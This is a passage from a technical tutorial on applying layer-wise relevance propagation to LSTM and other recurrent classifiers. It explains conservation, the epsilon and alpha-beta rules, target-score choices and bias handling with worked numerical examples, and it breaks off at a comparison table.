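# Explaining recurrent neural network classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation: the alpha-beta rules and what relevance maps can and cannot show

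## What LRP does and how a recurrent classifier reaches its score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It divides the score that the network computed for a class, such as "very negative" for a sentence from a film review, among the inputs. Each word gets a share, called its relevance, which is positive if it counts toward the class and negative if it counts against it. Together, the shares make up a relevance map, which people often draw as a heatmap.

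Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and tried it on photographs, handwritten digits and synthetic shapes. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) extended it to recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They tested it on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, that sorted film-review sentences into five classes from very negative to very positive.

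Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks for much language work, and *An Objective Performance Evaluation of the LSTM Networks in Time Series Classification* (Sunil and Balasingam, 2026) describes convolutional networks and hybrids as the preferred choice for classifying time series. Medicine still regularly uses recurrent classifiers. *Automated Triage for New Keratoconus Referrals Using Multimodal Deep Learning* compared architectures at predicting, from two clinic visits, whether a disease of the cornea would progress within two years. The LSTM reached an AUC of 0.93 and the Transformer 0.84. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) *A Representation-Consistent Gated Recurrent Framework for Robust Medical Time-Series Classification* (2026) describes other recent uses, including intensive-care monitoring,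 heart traces and wearable sensors.

### From a sequence to a score

An ordinary feed-forward network takes an input of fixed length and passes it through a stack of layers. A patient's record has no fixed length. A recurrent network copes by reading the record one time step at a time and keeping a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state. In the simplest version,

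$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant called the bias, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights carry no time index. The network applies the same $W$, $U$ and $b$ at step 1 and at step 100, so one set of weights serves sequences of any length.

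The formula refers back to its own earlier output, which looks like a loop, but LRP works layer by layer and needs a definite order of layers. Unrolling provides that order by writing out a separate copy of the computation for each time step and connecting each copy to the next through the hidden state. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that a sequence of 100 measurements then becomes a feed-forward network about 100 layers deep. Unlike in an image classifier, all the layers share their weights, and the inputs enter at different layers. The first measurement passes through all 100 copies before reaching the output, while the last passes through only one.

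That depth makes simple recurrent networks hard to train, because the error signal tends to vanish or blow up on its way back through the copies. The LSTM was designed to avoid this. It adds a memory cell, whose content (the cell state) carries over from step to step by addition, and a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much passes. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write the common form as six equations:

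| Quantity | Formula | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cell input | $z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z)$ | new content on offer at this step |
| Input gate | $i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i)$ | how much of the new content to add |
| Forget gate | $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f)$ | how much of the old memory to keep |
| Cell state | $c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ | the updated memory |
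| Output gate | $o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o)$ | how much of the memory to release |
| Cell output | $y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ | the part that the rest of the network receives |

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element. The cell output $y_t$ has the same role as $h_t$ in the simple network, and many papers call it the hidden state and write it as $h_t$.

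Suppose a memory cell holds 1.0, the forget gate is 0.8, the cell input is 0.5 and the input gate is 0.9. The new cell state is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25. With an output gate of 0.5, the cell output is 0.5 × tanh(1.25), or about 0.42. Much of the difficulty in applying LRP to LSTMs comes from these multiplications. An ordinary layer multiplies a computed number by a fixed weight, but an LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal, and both depend on the input.

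After the last time step $T$, a linear layer turns the final cell output into one score per class:

$$S = v \cdot y_T + b$$

Each class has its own weights $v$ and bias $b$, and therefore its own score, also called a logit. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier that Sunil and Balasingam tested works this way, with 16 numbers in its final hidden state and two classes. LRP usually divides up the score $S$ rather than the probability.

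### Dividing the score backward

LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass is the ordinary prediction, during which the program stores the activation (the output value) of every neuron. The backward pass starts by assigning the score $S$ as relevance to the output neuron of the class under study and zero to the other output neurons. Working back from the output to the input, it then splits each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, and each of those sums the relevance it receives. In an unrolled recurrent network, the same procedure runs from the last time step to the first, and at every step some of the relevance goes to that step's input.

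One constraint governs the splitting. Let $k$ be a neuron, let $j$ run over the neurons that feed it, and write $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ for the relevance that $k$ hands to $j$. Then

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

The left-hand equation is conservation for one neuron: it passes down exactly as much as it received. The right-hand equation defines the relevance of a lower neuron as the sum of what arrives. Put together, they make the total the same in every layer, since adding up all the messages between two layers gives the same result whichever end you count from. Repeat this down to the inputs and you get conservation for the whole network,

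$$\sum_{t}\sum_{d} R_{t,d} = S$$

where $R_{t,d}$ is the relevance of feature $d$ at time step $t$. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit: inject a current at one end, and the currents that come out at the other ends must add up to it. In practice the equality is only approximate, because the biases take a share of the relevance that never reaches an input, and some propagation rules absorb a little more.

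Conservation matters more in a recurrent network than in an image classifier because the recurrent network's inputs enter at different depths. If total relevance could grow by a few per cent at each step back, the early inputs would end up with very large relevance merely for being early. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) demonstrates this on a synthetic two-class task with 100 time steps, in which the input at step 80 should stand out. It did under a related propagation scheme that normalised relevance to keep the total constant, but without the normalisation, relevance exploded in the early steps.

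But conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues made this point with a linear classifier. Suppose two inputs contribute +5 and −3 to a score of 2. Splitting the score in proportion to their absolute sizes gives 1.25 and 0.75. These shares add up to 2, but both are positive, so the input that lowered the score appears to support the class. Assigning +5 and −3 also adds up to 2, and it shows that the second input counted against the class. Bach and colleagues therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can satisfy. A particular way of splitting is called a propagation rule, and two rules can produce quite different maps of the same prediction.

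### Three questions about one score

Someone who asks which inputs "mattered" may be asking any of three questions. LRP is meant to show how the score the network actually gave divides among the inputs. The gradient, which is the derivative of the score with respect to each input, shows how the score would move if an input changed by a tiny amount. Occlusion measures how the score would change if an input were missing, by blanking out the input, running the network again and recording the drop. It needs a new forward pass for every input, so it is slow on long sequences.

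Montavon and colleagues use a car detector to illustrate the difference between the gradient and a decomposition. The gradient shows "what makes this image more/less a car", while a decomposition shows what makes it a car in the first place.

The answers can differ even for a linear score with two inputs. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. If $x_1$ is 100,000 dollars and $x_2$ is 1,000 dollars, the model predicts 115,000 dollars. We add the assumption that investors typically put 120,000 dollars into the first investment and 500 dollars into the second.

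| Measure | $x_1$ = 100,000 | $x_2$ = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the prediction | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 |
| Drop when zero replaces the input | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Drop when the typical value replaces the input | −21,000 | 5,000 |

Most of the predicted capital comes from $x_1$, but an extra dollar in $x_2$ would raise the prediction far more. The gradient also doesn't depend on how much the investor put in. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the gradient in a linear model is just the weight, which is the same for every case. If this investor had put nothing into $x_2$, its share of the predicted capital would be zero, but its gradient would still be 10.

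In a linear model without interactions, occlusion always agrees with the shares if a missing input is set to zero, but the agreement ends if it is replaced with another value. Compared with the typical investor, $x_1$ has a negative effect, because 100,000 is less than most people put in. The choice of replacement matters for clinical data. A heart rate of zero is hardly a neutral way to represent a missing reading, so an analyst may well substitute an average, and the result is then a comparison with an average patient.

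Because an LSTM multiplies values together, even replacing them with zero no longer divides up the score. If a score is a gate of 0.5 times a signal of 4, it equals 2. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole score, so occlusion credits each with 2, for a total of 4. A conserving method must assign a total of 2, so it needs a rule for how much of that, if any, goes to the gate.

Gradients and LRP relevance can differ widely in a trained network. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small feed-forward network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations used as a standard model of chaos, and computed both measures at 500 points. They compared the gradients with a group of methods made up of LRP and the closely related Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input by its gradient. The correlations ranged from −0.08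 to 0.02 when both sign and size were considered, and reached at most 0.35 when signs were ignored. These figures will not carry over to an LSTM classifier, because they come from a forecasting network with three inputs, but they are a good reason not to use a relevance map to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, a map may assign a large positive share of the score to a patient's heart rate at 3 a.m. even though a slightly lower heart rate would barely change the score, or would even raise it.

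## Choosing the score to explain and dividing it across one weighted layer

The analyst must first choose which output number LRP will divide. For a film-review classifier with five classes, this can be one of the five scores, one of the five probabilities, or the difference between two scores. Each choice produces a different relevance map of the same sentence.

### Score or probability

The usual choice is the score before the softmax, as in the 2017 sentiment paper by Arras and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same choice in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods.

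In *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, Yang, Tresp and colleagues divided the predicted probability instead. Their LSTM-based model predicted whether a patient with metastatic breast cancer would receive antihormone therapy or chemotherapy. For one patient, the predicted probability of antihormone therapy was 0.754, so they divided that amount.

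A probability flattens out near 1, although it is easier to explain to a doctor than a score. If the only rival class has a score of 0, scores of 4 and 8 become probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, so doubling the score barely changes the total relevance to divide. A probability also depends on the scores of all the classes, but LRP started from one output neuron follows only that class's weights, so an input that helped the class win by lowering a rival's score gets no credit for it.

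The score also has a weakness, because one class's score alone does not show whether that class won. Adding 10 to every class's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a score of 12 may belong to the winning class or to a losing one. Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) took film-review sentences that an LSTM had misclassified and removed up to three words from each, starting with those that counted most against the true class. They ranked the words by occlusion, once by the change in the score and once by the change in the probability. Relative to random removal, ranking by probability improved accuracy about twice as much as ranking by score. They attributed this to the score ignoring the other classes. The experiment used occlusion rather than LRP, but LRP divides the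 same score.

### The true class or the predicted class

When the classifier is right, the true class and the predicted class are the same, and Yang and colleagues computed relevance only for correctly predicted classes. When it is wrong, a map for the true class shows which inputs counted for and against the right answer, while a map for the predicted class shows which inputs supported the mistake.

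Arras and colleagues explained the classification of "it never fails to engage us" using both choices of target class. The sentence's true class is "very positive", but the LSTM misclassified it. Their 2017 paper used the true class as the target, and "fails" received strongly negative relevance, meaning it was evidence against that class. Their 2019 comparison explained the predicted class. They concluded from that map, and from shortened versions of the sentence, that the strong sentiment attached to "fails" had outweighed "never".

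For understanding single predictions, they recommend explaining the predicted class. They found its maps more helpful in their experiments, which they consider intuitive because the model is most confident about that class. They judged this by looking at the maps and did not measure it. The predicted class is also the practical choice in live use, where nobody knows the true class yet. The true class remains useful for testing, where the analyst has labels and wants to know what prevented the correct answer.

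### Why this class and not that one

A map of one class's score explains that class "in isolation from other classes", as *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) puts it. Suppose a review scores 4 for "very negative" and 3 for "negative". The word "boring" may well have raised both scores. It will then have high relevance for "very negative", even though it may not have affected which class scored higher.

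Subtracting one score from the other addresses this. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, studied a language model that had to continue "The keys on the table" with "is" or "are". Hao started LRP with the score of "are" at its output neuron, the negative of the score of "is" at its own, and zero at all others. The total to divide was therefore the difference between the two scores. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a constant added to every score, cancels out. In a two-class softmax classifier, this difference also determines the probability, so it is a good default there.

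Even when the explained score is a difference, relevance can fall on words that don't determine the answer. On simple sentences such as "The senators laugh", Hao's model always scored the correct verb form higher, but the subject noun had the largest relevance (ignoring sign) in only 65% of cases. The word "the" often received at least as much relevance as the noun, even though it is the same in singular and plural.

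With many classes, the analyst may want to compare the target with all the others at once. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) developed contrastive LRP for this purpose in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, after finding that ordinary LRP maps of image classifiers hardly changed with the class. For a picture containing a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" and "elephant" maps each highlighted both animals. Contrastive LRP computes a second map for "not zebra" by spreading the zebra score evenly over all the other classes and propagating it back. It then subtracts this map from the original and sets negative values to zero. A variant builds the "not zebra" map by reversing the signs of the zebra neuron's incoming weights.

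To test the maps, Gu and colleagues covered a small patch around the most relevant pixel and measured how far the class score fell. In AlexNet, an early image network, the average drop rose from 0.162 with LRP to 0.209 with contrastive LRP. In the deeper VGG16, the drop rose only from 0.371 to 0.384. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, did better than both on VGG16, at 0.448.

LSTM maps are probably more sensitive to the class than the maps Gu and colleagues studied. They attribute the insensitivity to max-pooling and ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Together, these determine which neurons can receive relevance, whatever the class. A standard LSTM uses neither. Gu and colleagues also used a rule that counts only positive contributions in all layers but the first, so their maps could show little evidence against a class. In the sentiment LSTM, where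 relevance could be negative, Arras and colleagues found that "funnier" and "charm" had the highest relevance for "very positive", and "wrong" and "n't" the lowest. Sensitivity to the class is still easy to check by computing maps for two classes and seeing whether they differ.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to spreading the penalty evenly. With 1,000 classes, the elephant in the zebra picture gets only 1/999 of the penalty, the same as a class that is nowhere in the picture. They start from the gradient of the target's probability with respect to each class's score. The starting values are $p_t(1-p_t)$ for the target and $-p_t p_n$ for each other class, where $p_t$ and $p_n$ are their probabilities, so the most probable of the other classes gets the largest penalty. When the target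 is a minor part of the picture, the penalty can overwhelm the target's relevance.

Here are the starting values for a review with scores of 4, 3 and 1, with "very negative" as the target:

| What LRP starts from | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Difference from "negative" | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
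| Contrastive LRP | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Softmax gradient | 0.208 | −0.183 | −0.025 | 0 |

The last two rows each add up to zero, so those maps do not divide a score among the inputs. They show which inputs favour the target over its rivals, but their totals do not measure the amount of evidence.

### LRP-0 and the epsilon rule

With a starting value in place, LRP needs a rule for splitting it. Consider a neuron $k$ fed by neurons $j$ with activations $a_j$ through weights $w_{jk}$. It adds up the contributions $a_j w_{jk}$ and its bias $b_k$ and applies an activation function $g$:

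$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = g(z_k)$$

(Here $z_k$ is the sum at any neuron, not the LSTM's cell input $z_t$.) The basic rule, LRP-0, gives each lower neuron a share of the relevance in proportion to its signed contribution:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

The activation function does not appear in the rule. Hao explains why with an example about income tax. Alice has two part-time jobs, and the tax on her total income is not proportional to it. The natural way to divide her take-home pay between the jobs is in proportion to her gross pay from each. If she earns 600 dollars from the first and 400 from the second and keeps 800, then 480 came from the first and 320 from the second, whatever the tax formula.

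A neuron with no bias might receive contributions of +4, +1 and −3, which sum to 2. If the neuron's relevance is also 2, each input's share under LRP-0 equals its contribution. If the relevance were 1, each share would be half as large.

The trouble comes when contributions nearly cancel. With +4, +1 and −4.9 the sum is only 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 40, 10 and −49. These shares still add up to 1, so conservation gives no warning. As Bach and colleagues point out, there is no limit to how large the shares can get as $z_k$ approaches zero. Their epsilon rule adds a small positive number $\varepsilon$, the stabiliser, to the size of the denominator:

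$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

The sign function makes sure that the stabiliser always pushes the denominator away from zero. The price is that some relevance disappears:

| Contributions | Relevance to divide | $\varepsilon$ | Shares | Absorbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +4, +1, −3 | 2 | 0 | 4, 1, −3 | 0 |
| +4, +1, −3 | 2 | 1 | 2.67, 0.67, −2 | 0.67 |
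| +4, +1, −4.9 | 1 | 0 | 40, 10, −49 | 0 |
| +4, +1, −4.9 | 1 | 0.001 | 39.6, 9.9, −48.5 | 0.01 |
| +4, +1, −4.9 | 1 | 1 | 3.64, 0.91, −4.45 | 0.91 |

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the neuron whose contributions sum to 2 loses a third of its relevance, and the one whose contributions nearly cancel loses 91%. The stabiliser shrinks every share within a neuron by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. It still changes the map across a layer, because it removes a much larger fraction of the relevance from neurons with weak or contradictory input. In their chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues observe that a large $\varepsilon$ tends to keep only the most salient parts of an explanation.

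Published work on recurrent networks has mostly used tiny values. The 2017 sentiment paper and *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) both set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, and Yang and colleagues set it to 0.0001. As the table shows, 0.001 prevents division by zero but does almost nothing about a sum of 0.1. (The alpha-beta rule tackles cancellation differently, by treating positive and negative contributions separately.)

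A neuron with a tiny sum usually has little relevance to pass on, because LRP-0 assigns relevance to a neuron in proportion to its activation, and a tanh or ReLU neuron whose inputs cancel has an activation near zero. The danger is greatest when a neuron receives its relevance in some other way, as an output neuron does when the explanation starts from a probability.

Suppose a two-class model with a sigmoid output adds up +4, +1 and −4.9 for a patient. The score is 0.1 and the probability 0.525. Dividing the score gives relevances of 4, 1 and −4.9. Dividing the probability gives 21, 5.2 and −25.7, which are large relevances for a prediction so close to 0.5. If the score were slightly below zero, the probability would still be positive, and every sign in the map would flip. These problems arise because a sigmoid returns 0.5 when its input is zero, whereas tanh and ReLU return zero. Bach and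 colleagues suggest subtracting 0.5 from the probability first, so that zero stands for maximal uncertainty. That leaves 0.025 to divide here, which gives relevances of about 1, 0.25 and −1.2.

Contrastive starting values can cause the same reversal under LRP-0. Contrastive LRP assigns a negative starting value to every rival class. If a rival's score is also negative, dividing the starting value by the score gives a positive factor, so inputs that support the rival receive positive relevance. Hao's difference avoids this because each class starts from its own score.

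### What happens to the bias

The bias is part of $z_k$, so it receives a share of the relevance, but that share belongs to no input. With a bias of 2, the neuron with contributions of +4, +1 and −3 has a sum of 4. If the relevance is also 4, LRP-0 gives the inputs 4, 1 and −3, which add up to 2, and assigns the other 2 to the bias. A negative bias has the opposite effect. With a bias of −1 and a relevance of 1, the inputs still get 4, 1 and −3, so they receive twice as much relevance in total as the neuron had. The total over the inputs can therefore be above or below the score.

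The alternative is to spread the bias's share over the inputs. In their 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues write both options as one formula with a switch $\delta$, where $N$ is the number of lower neurons:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk} + \dfrac{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k) + \delta\, b_k}{N}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

With $\delta = 0$, the bias absorbs its share. With $\delta = 1$, each input gets an equal part of the bias's share and of the share due to the stabiliser $\varepsilon$, so the total is exactly conserved. In the example with a bias of 2, ignoring the tiny stabiliser, the inputs' shares become 4.67, 1.67 and −2.33, which add up to 4. The rule of Yang and colleagues also returns the stabiliser's share to the inputs in equal parts.

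Setting $\delta = 1$ conserves relevance exactly, but the equal portions it gives the inputs don't depend on what they contributed. Even a neuron with an activation of zero gets one. When Arras and colleagues deleted words in order of relevance, $\delta = 0$ did slightly better than $\delta = 1$, and they made it their default. A stronger argument for $\delta = 0$ is that a bias is the same for every patient or sentence, so its share gives no information about any particular one.

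The missing relevance should still appear in the accounts. Hao writes conservation with the biases as recipients in their own right:

$$\sum_{\text{outputs}} R = \sum_{\text{inputs}} R + \sum_{\text{biases}} R$$

When the stabiliser is negligible, this equation holds and shows how much of the score the inputs account for. In an LSTM, the sum over biases can have many terms, because the unrolled network reuses the cell input's bias at every time step.

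### When LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

In some networks, LRP-0 gives the same map as Gradient×Input. To see which ones, we define $c_k = R_k / a_k$, each neuron's relevance divided by its activation. Summing the LRP-0 shares that reach neuron $j$ gives the left-hand equation below. The right-hand equation is the chain rule for gradients.

$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{g(z_k)}{z_k}\, c_k \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j} = \sum_k w_{jk}\, g'(z_k)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k}$$

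The gradient and the ratio of relevance to activation both start at 1 at the output if LRP starts from the score. They stay equal through every earlier layer if $g(z)/z$ equals the slope $g'(z)$ at every neuron. ReLU meets this condition because the ratio and the slope are both 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. Max-pooling also meets it because it passes on the largest value unchanged. Arras and colleagues therefore limit the equivalence to networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLU and max-pooling, with no stabiliser.

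Sarpong and Commey state the equality for ReLU networks without biases. The derivation also works with biases if they keep their own share of the relevance, but then the relevances no longer add up to the score. Spreading the biases' share over the inputs breaks the equality.

An LSTM fails the condition because of tanh. At $z = 0.1$ the difference is negligible, since $\tanh(z)/z$ is 0.997 and the slope is 0.990. At $z = 2$ the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07, so LRP-0 passes back nearly seven times as much as Gradient×Input. When a tanh neuron is close to its limit, a small change in its input barely changes its output. Gradient×Input therefore gives the inputs behind it very little relevance, while LRP-0 still credits them for producing the neuron's large output.

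Gradient×Input and LRP also differ where a gate multiplies a signal. Like occlusion, Gradient×Input assigns the whole product to the gate and again to the signal, so its total is twice the amount LRP distributes.

This has caused confusion in comparisons of methods. When Ancona and colleagues studied recurrent networks, they passed relevance through the products by ordinary gradient backpropagation. Arras and colleagues object that this violates conservation, and they consider the study's results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

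## The alpha-beta rule: definition, arithmetic and justification

The epsilon rule keeps relevance from exploding when contributions nearly cancel, but it discards some of it. In the same 2015 paper, Bach and colleagues proposed another remedy, dividing relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. Two parameters, alpha and beta, set how much each group gets.

### The formula and its sign conventions

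Write $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. Let $z_{jk}^+$ be the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let $z_{jk}^-$ be the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Then

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+ + b_k^+} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^- + b_k^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\quad \beta \ge 0$$

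where $i$ runs over all the neurons that feed $k$. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1, because its numerator and denominator have the same sign. Leaving the bias aside, the positive contributions share $\alpha R_k$ and the negative ones share $-\beta R_k$, which adds up to $R_k$. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues calls the amount that goes to the negative contributions "counter-relevance".

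Bach and colleagues had two reasons for the rule. First, it puts positive and negative contributions in separate denominators, so they cannot cancel and no stabiliser is needed to absorb relevance. A bias still takes a share of the relevance, as it does under LRP-0. Second, the user can decide how much weight to give to evidence against the class. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) set beta to 0 because early Alzheimer's disease may affect only small areas of the brain, and they worried that evidence from the surrounding healthy tissue would mask it. That choice makes sense for locating signs of disease, but it is less helpful when a patient has such signs and still gets a low score, because the map leaves out the evidence against the diagnosis.

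Sign conventions differ between papers, so it helps to check which one a paper uses before copying its settings. The 2015 paper puts a plus sign between the two terms and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so Bach and colleagues' setting for photographs is $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$. Later papers mostly use a minus sign, so the same setting becomes $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. Klingenberg and colleagues use a single parameter, with weights $1+\beta$ and $-\beta$. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) still require $\alpha + \beta = 1$ in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*.

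Mixing up the conventions produces incorrect relevance values. Suppose a neuron has contributions of +4, +1 and −3 and a relevance of 2, and someone enters α = 2 and β = 1 into code that expects the 2015 convention. The shares are then 3.2, 0.8 and +2, which add up to 6 instead of 2, and the input that lowered the neuron's sum now appears to support the class. Comparing the map's total with the score reveals the mistake.

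Checking the total does not reveal the problem with $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, a setting that the older convention allows and that Bach and colleagues use to illustrate conservation. For the same neuron, it gives shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 1. These add up to the correct total, but the negative contribution gets the largest positive share. The newer convention rules out this setting by requiring $\beta \ge 0$.

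### Two worked neurons

With the correct signs, the neuron's positive contributions add up to 5, so the input that contributes +4 gets four fifths of the positive group's relevance. That group gets 2, the neuron's own relevance, under alpha-1-beta-0, and 4 under alpha-2-beta-1. The table also shows the neuron whose contributions almost cancel, which LRP-0 handled poorly.

| Contributions | Relevance to divide | LRP-0 | Alpha-1-beta-0 | Alpha-2-beta-1 |
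| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +4, +1, −3 | 2 | 4, 1, −3 | 1.6, 0.4, 0 | 3.2, 0.8, −2 |
| +4, +1, −4.9 | 1 | 40, 10, −49 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1.6, 0.4, −1 |

The absolute sizes of the shares never add up to more than $\alpha + \beta$ times the neuron's relevance, however closely the contributions cancel. This limit is 1 times the relevance for alpha-1-beta-0 and 3 times for alpha-2-beta-1, although a factor of 3 can compound over many layers. Gibaru and Nyiri tested the rules' stability by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of the image network VGG-16. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, while the maps from the other rules they tested, including alpha-1-beta-0, changed by only 0.06% to 0.11%.

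A drawback of the rule is that it discards the relative size of the negative and positive contributions. As Bach and colleagues note, beta fixes the ratio of negative to positive relevance at every neuron, and for alpha-2-beta-1 it is always 1 to 2. Suppose a neuron has contributions of +4, +1 and −0.01 and a relevance of 4.99. LRP-0 returns the contributions unchanged. Alpha-2-beta-1 gives 7.98, 2.00 and −4.99, so an input with almost no effect receives a large negative share. The negative relevance in an alpha-2-beta-1 map therefore does not measure the strength of the evidence against the class. Alpha-1-beta-0 avoids this distortion by leaving out counter-evidence.

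### When one sign is missing

If the −0.01 shrinks to exactly zero, the fraction for negative contributions becomes 0/0. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that implementations usually drop that term. The positive contributions still share $\alpha R_k$, so alpha-2-beta-1 passes down twice the neuron's relevance. In their example, a hidden neuron with contributions of 2, 1 and 1 has a relevance of 12 and passes down 24. The inputs and the bias then receive a total of 18, although the score was 6.

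The problem is worse when a neuron has no positive contributions, because the positive term is then undefined. Suppose the contributions are −1 and −2 and the neuron's relevance is 3. If the code drops the undefined term, alpha-2-beta-1 assigns −1 and −2 to the inputs, so the total is −3 instead of 3. Alpha-1-beta-0 assigns zero to both inputs, so all the relevance is lost. Gibaru and Nyiri found that alpha-1-beta-0 lost part of the score in ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network whose hidden values can be positive or negative.

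The correction gives all the relevance to the positive or negative contributions when only one of the two groups exists. The neuron with contributions of 2, 1 and 1 passes down 6, 3 and 3, and the neuron with −1 and −2 passes down 1 and 2. An LSTM layer with dozens of inputs will rarely need the correction, since it nearly always has contributions of both signs. A network that reads three vital signs might need it, especially at the first time step, when the previous hidden state is usually zero and contributes nothing.

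The correction restores the sum, but it makes the relevances jump when the first negative contribution appears. With contributions of +4, +1 and 0 and a relevance of 5, the shares are 4, 1 and 0. If the last contribution becomes very slightly negative, they change to about 8, 2 and −5. Gibaru and Nyiri show the same effect in a small network with two inputs and a bias. When a hidden neuron switches on and supplies the first negative contribution to the output, the relevances jump from 6, 2 and 2 to 22, −16 and 4, even though the score barely changes. The relevances do not jump at that point under alpha-1-beta-0.

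### Neurons with negative output

Bach and colleagues considered the fixed ratio reasonable for ReLU neurons because these are active only when their summed input is positive. The positive contributions must then outweigh the negative ones, so it is fair to give them most of the credit. This reasoning does not extend to tanh neurons, which can also produce negative outputs. An LSTM uses tanh to compute both the candidate content for its memory and the value it reads out.

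If a tanh neuron receives contributions of +1 and −3, their sum is −2 and the neuron's output is about −0.96. Suppose a negative weight connects the neuron to the next layer, so that this output supports the class, and the neuron's relevance is +1. The input that contributed −3 is responsible for this support, and the other input worked against it. Alpha-1-beta-0 gives all the relevance to the input that contributed +1. Alpha-2-beta-1 gives that input 2 and the other −1, which gets both signs wrong. This happens because the formula sorts contributions by their own sign, regardless of the sign of the neuron's sum.

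The same thing can happen at the output, because a class score can be negative. If the final contributions are +1 and −3 and LRP starts from the score of −2, alpha-1-beta-0 assigns −2 to the input that raised the score and nothing to the input that lowered it.

A simple repair is to swap the roles of the two groups whenever the neuron's sum is negative. The gamma rule offers a more gradual version. Its original form, as *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) presents it, assumes non-negative activations and multiplies positive contributions by $1+\gamma$ before dividing the relevance in proportion. With $\gamma = 0$ this is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches alpha-1-beta-0. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) extends it to negative activations, by favouring the contributions that agree in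 sign with the neuron's output. In terms of contributions, and leaving out the bias, the generalised rule is

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk} + \gamma\, z_{jk}^{s}}{\sum_i \left(z_{ik} + \gamma\, z_{ik}^{s}\right)}\, R_k$$

where $s$ is the sign, + or −, of the neuron's sum $z_k$. For the tanh neuron above, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Share of the input contributing +1 | Share of the input contributing −3 |
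| --- | --- | --- |
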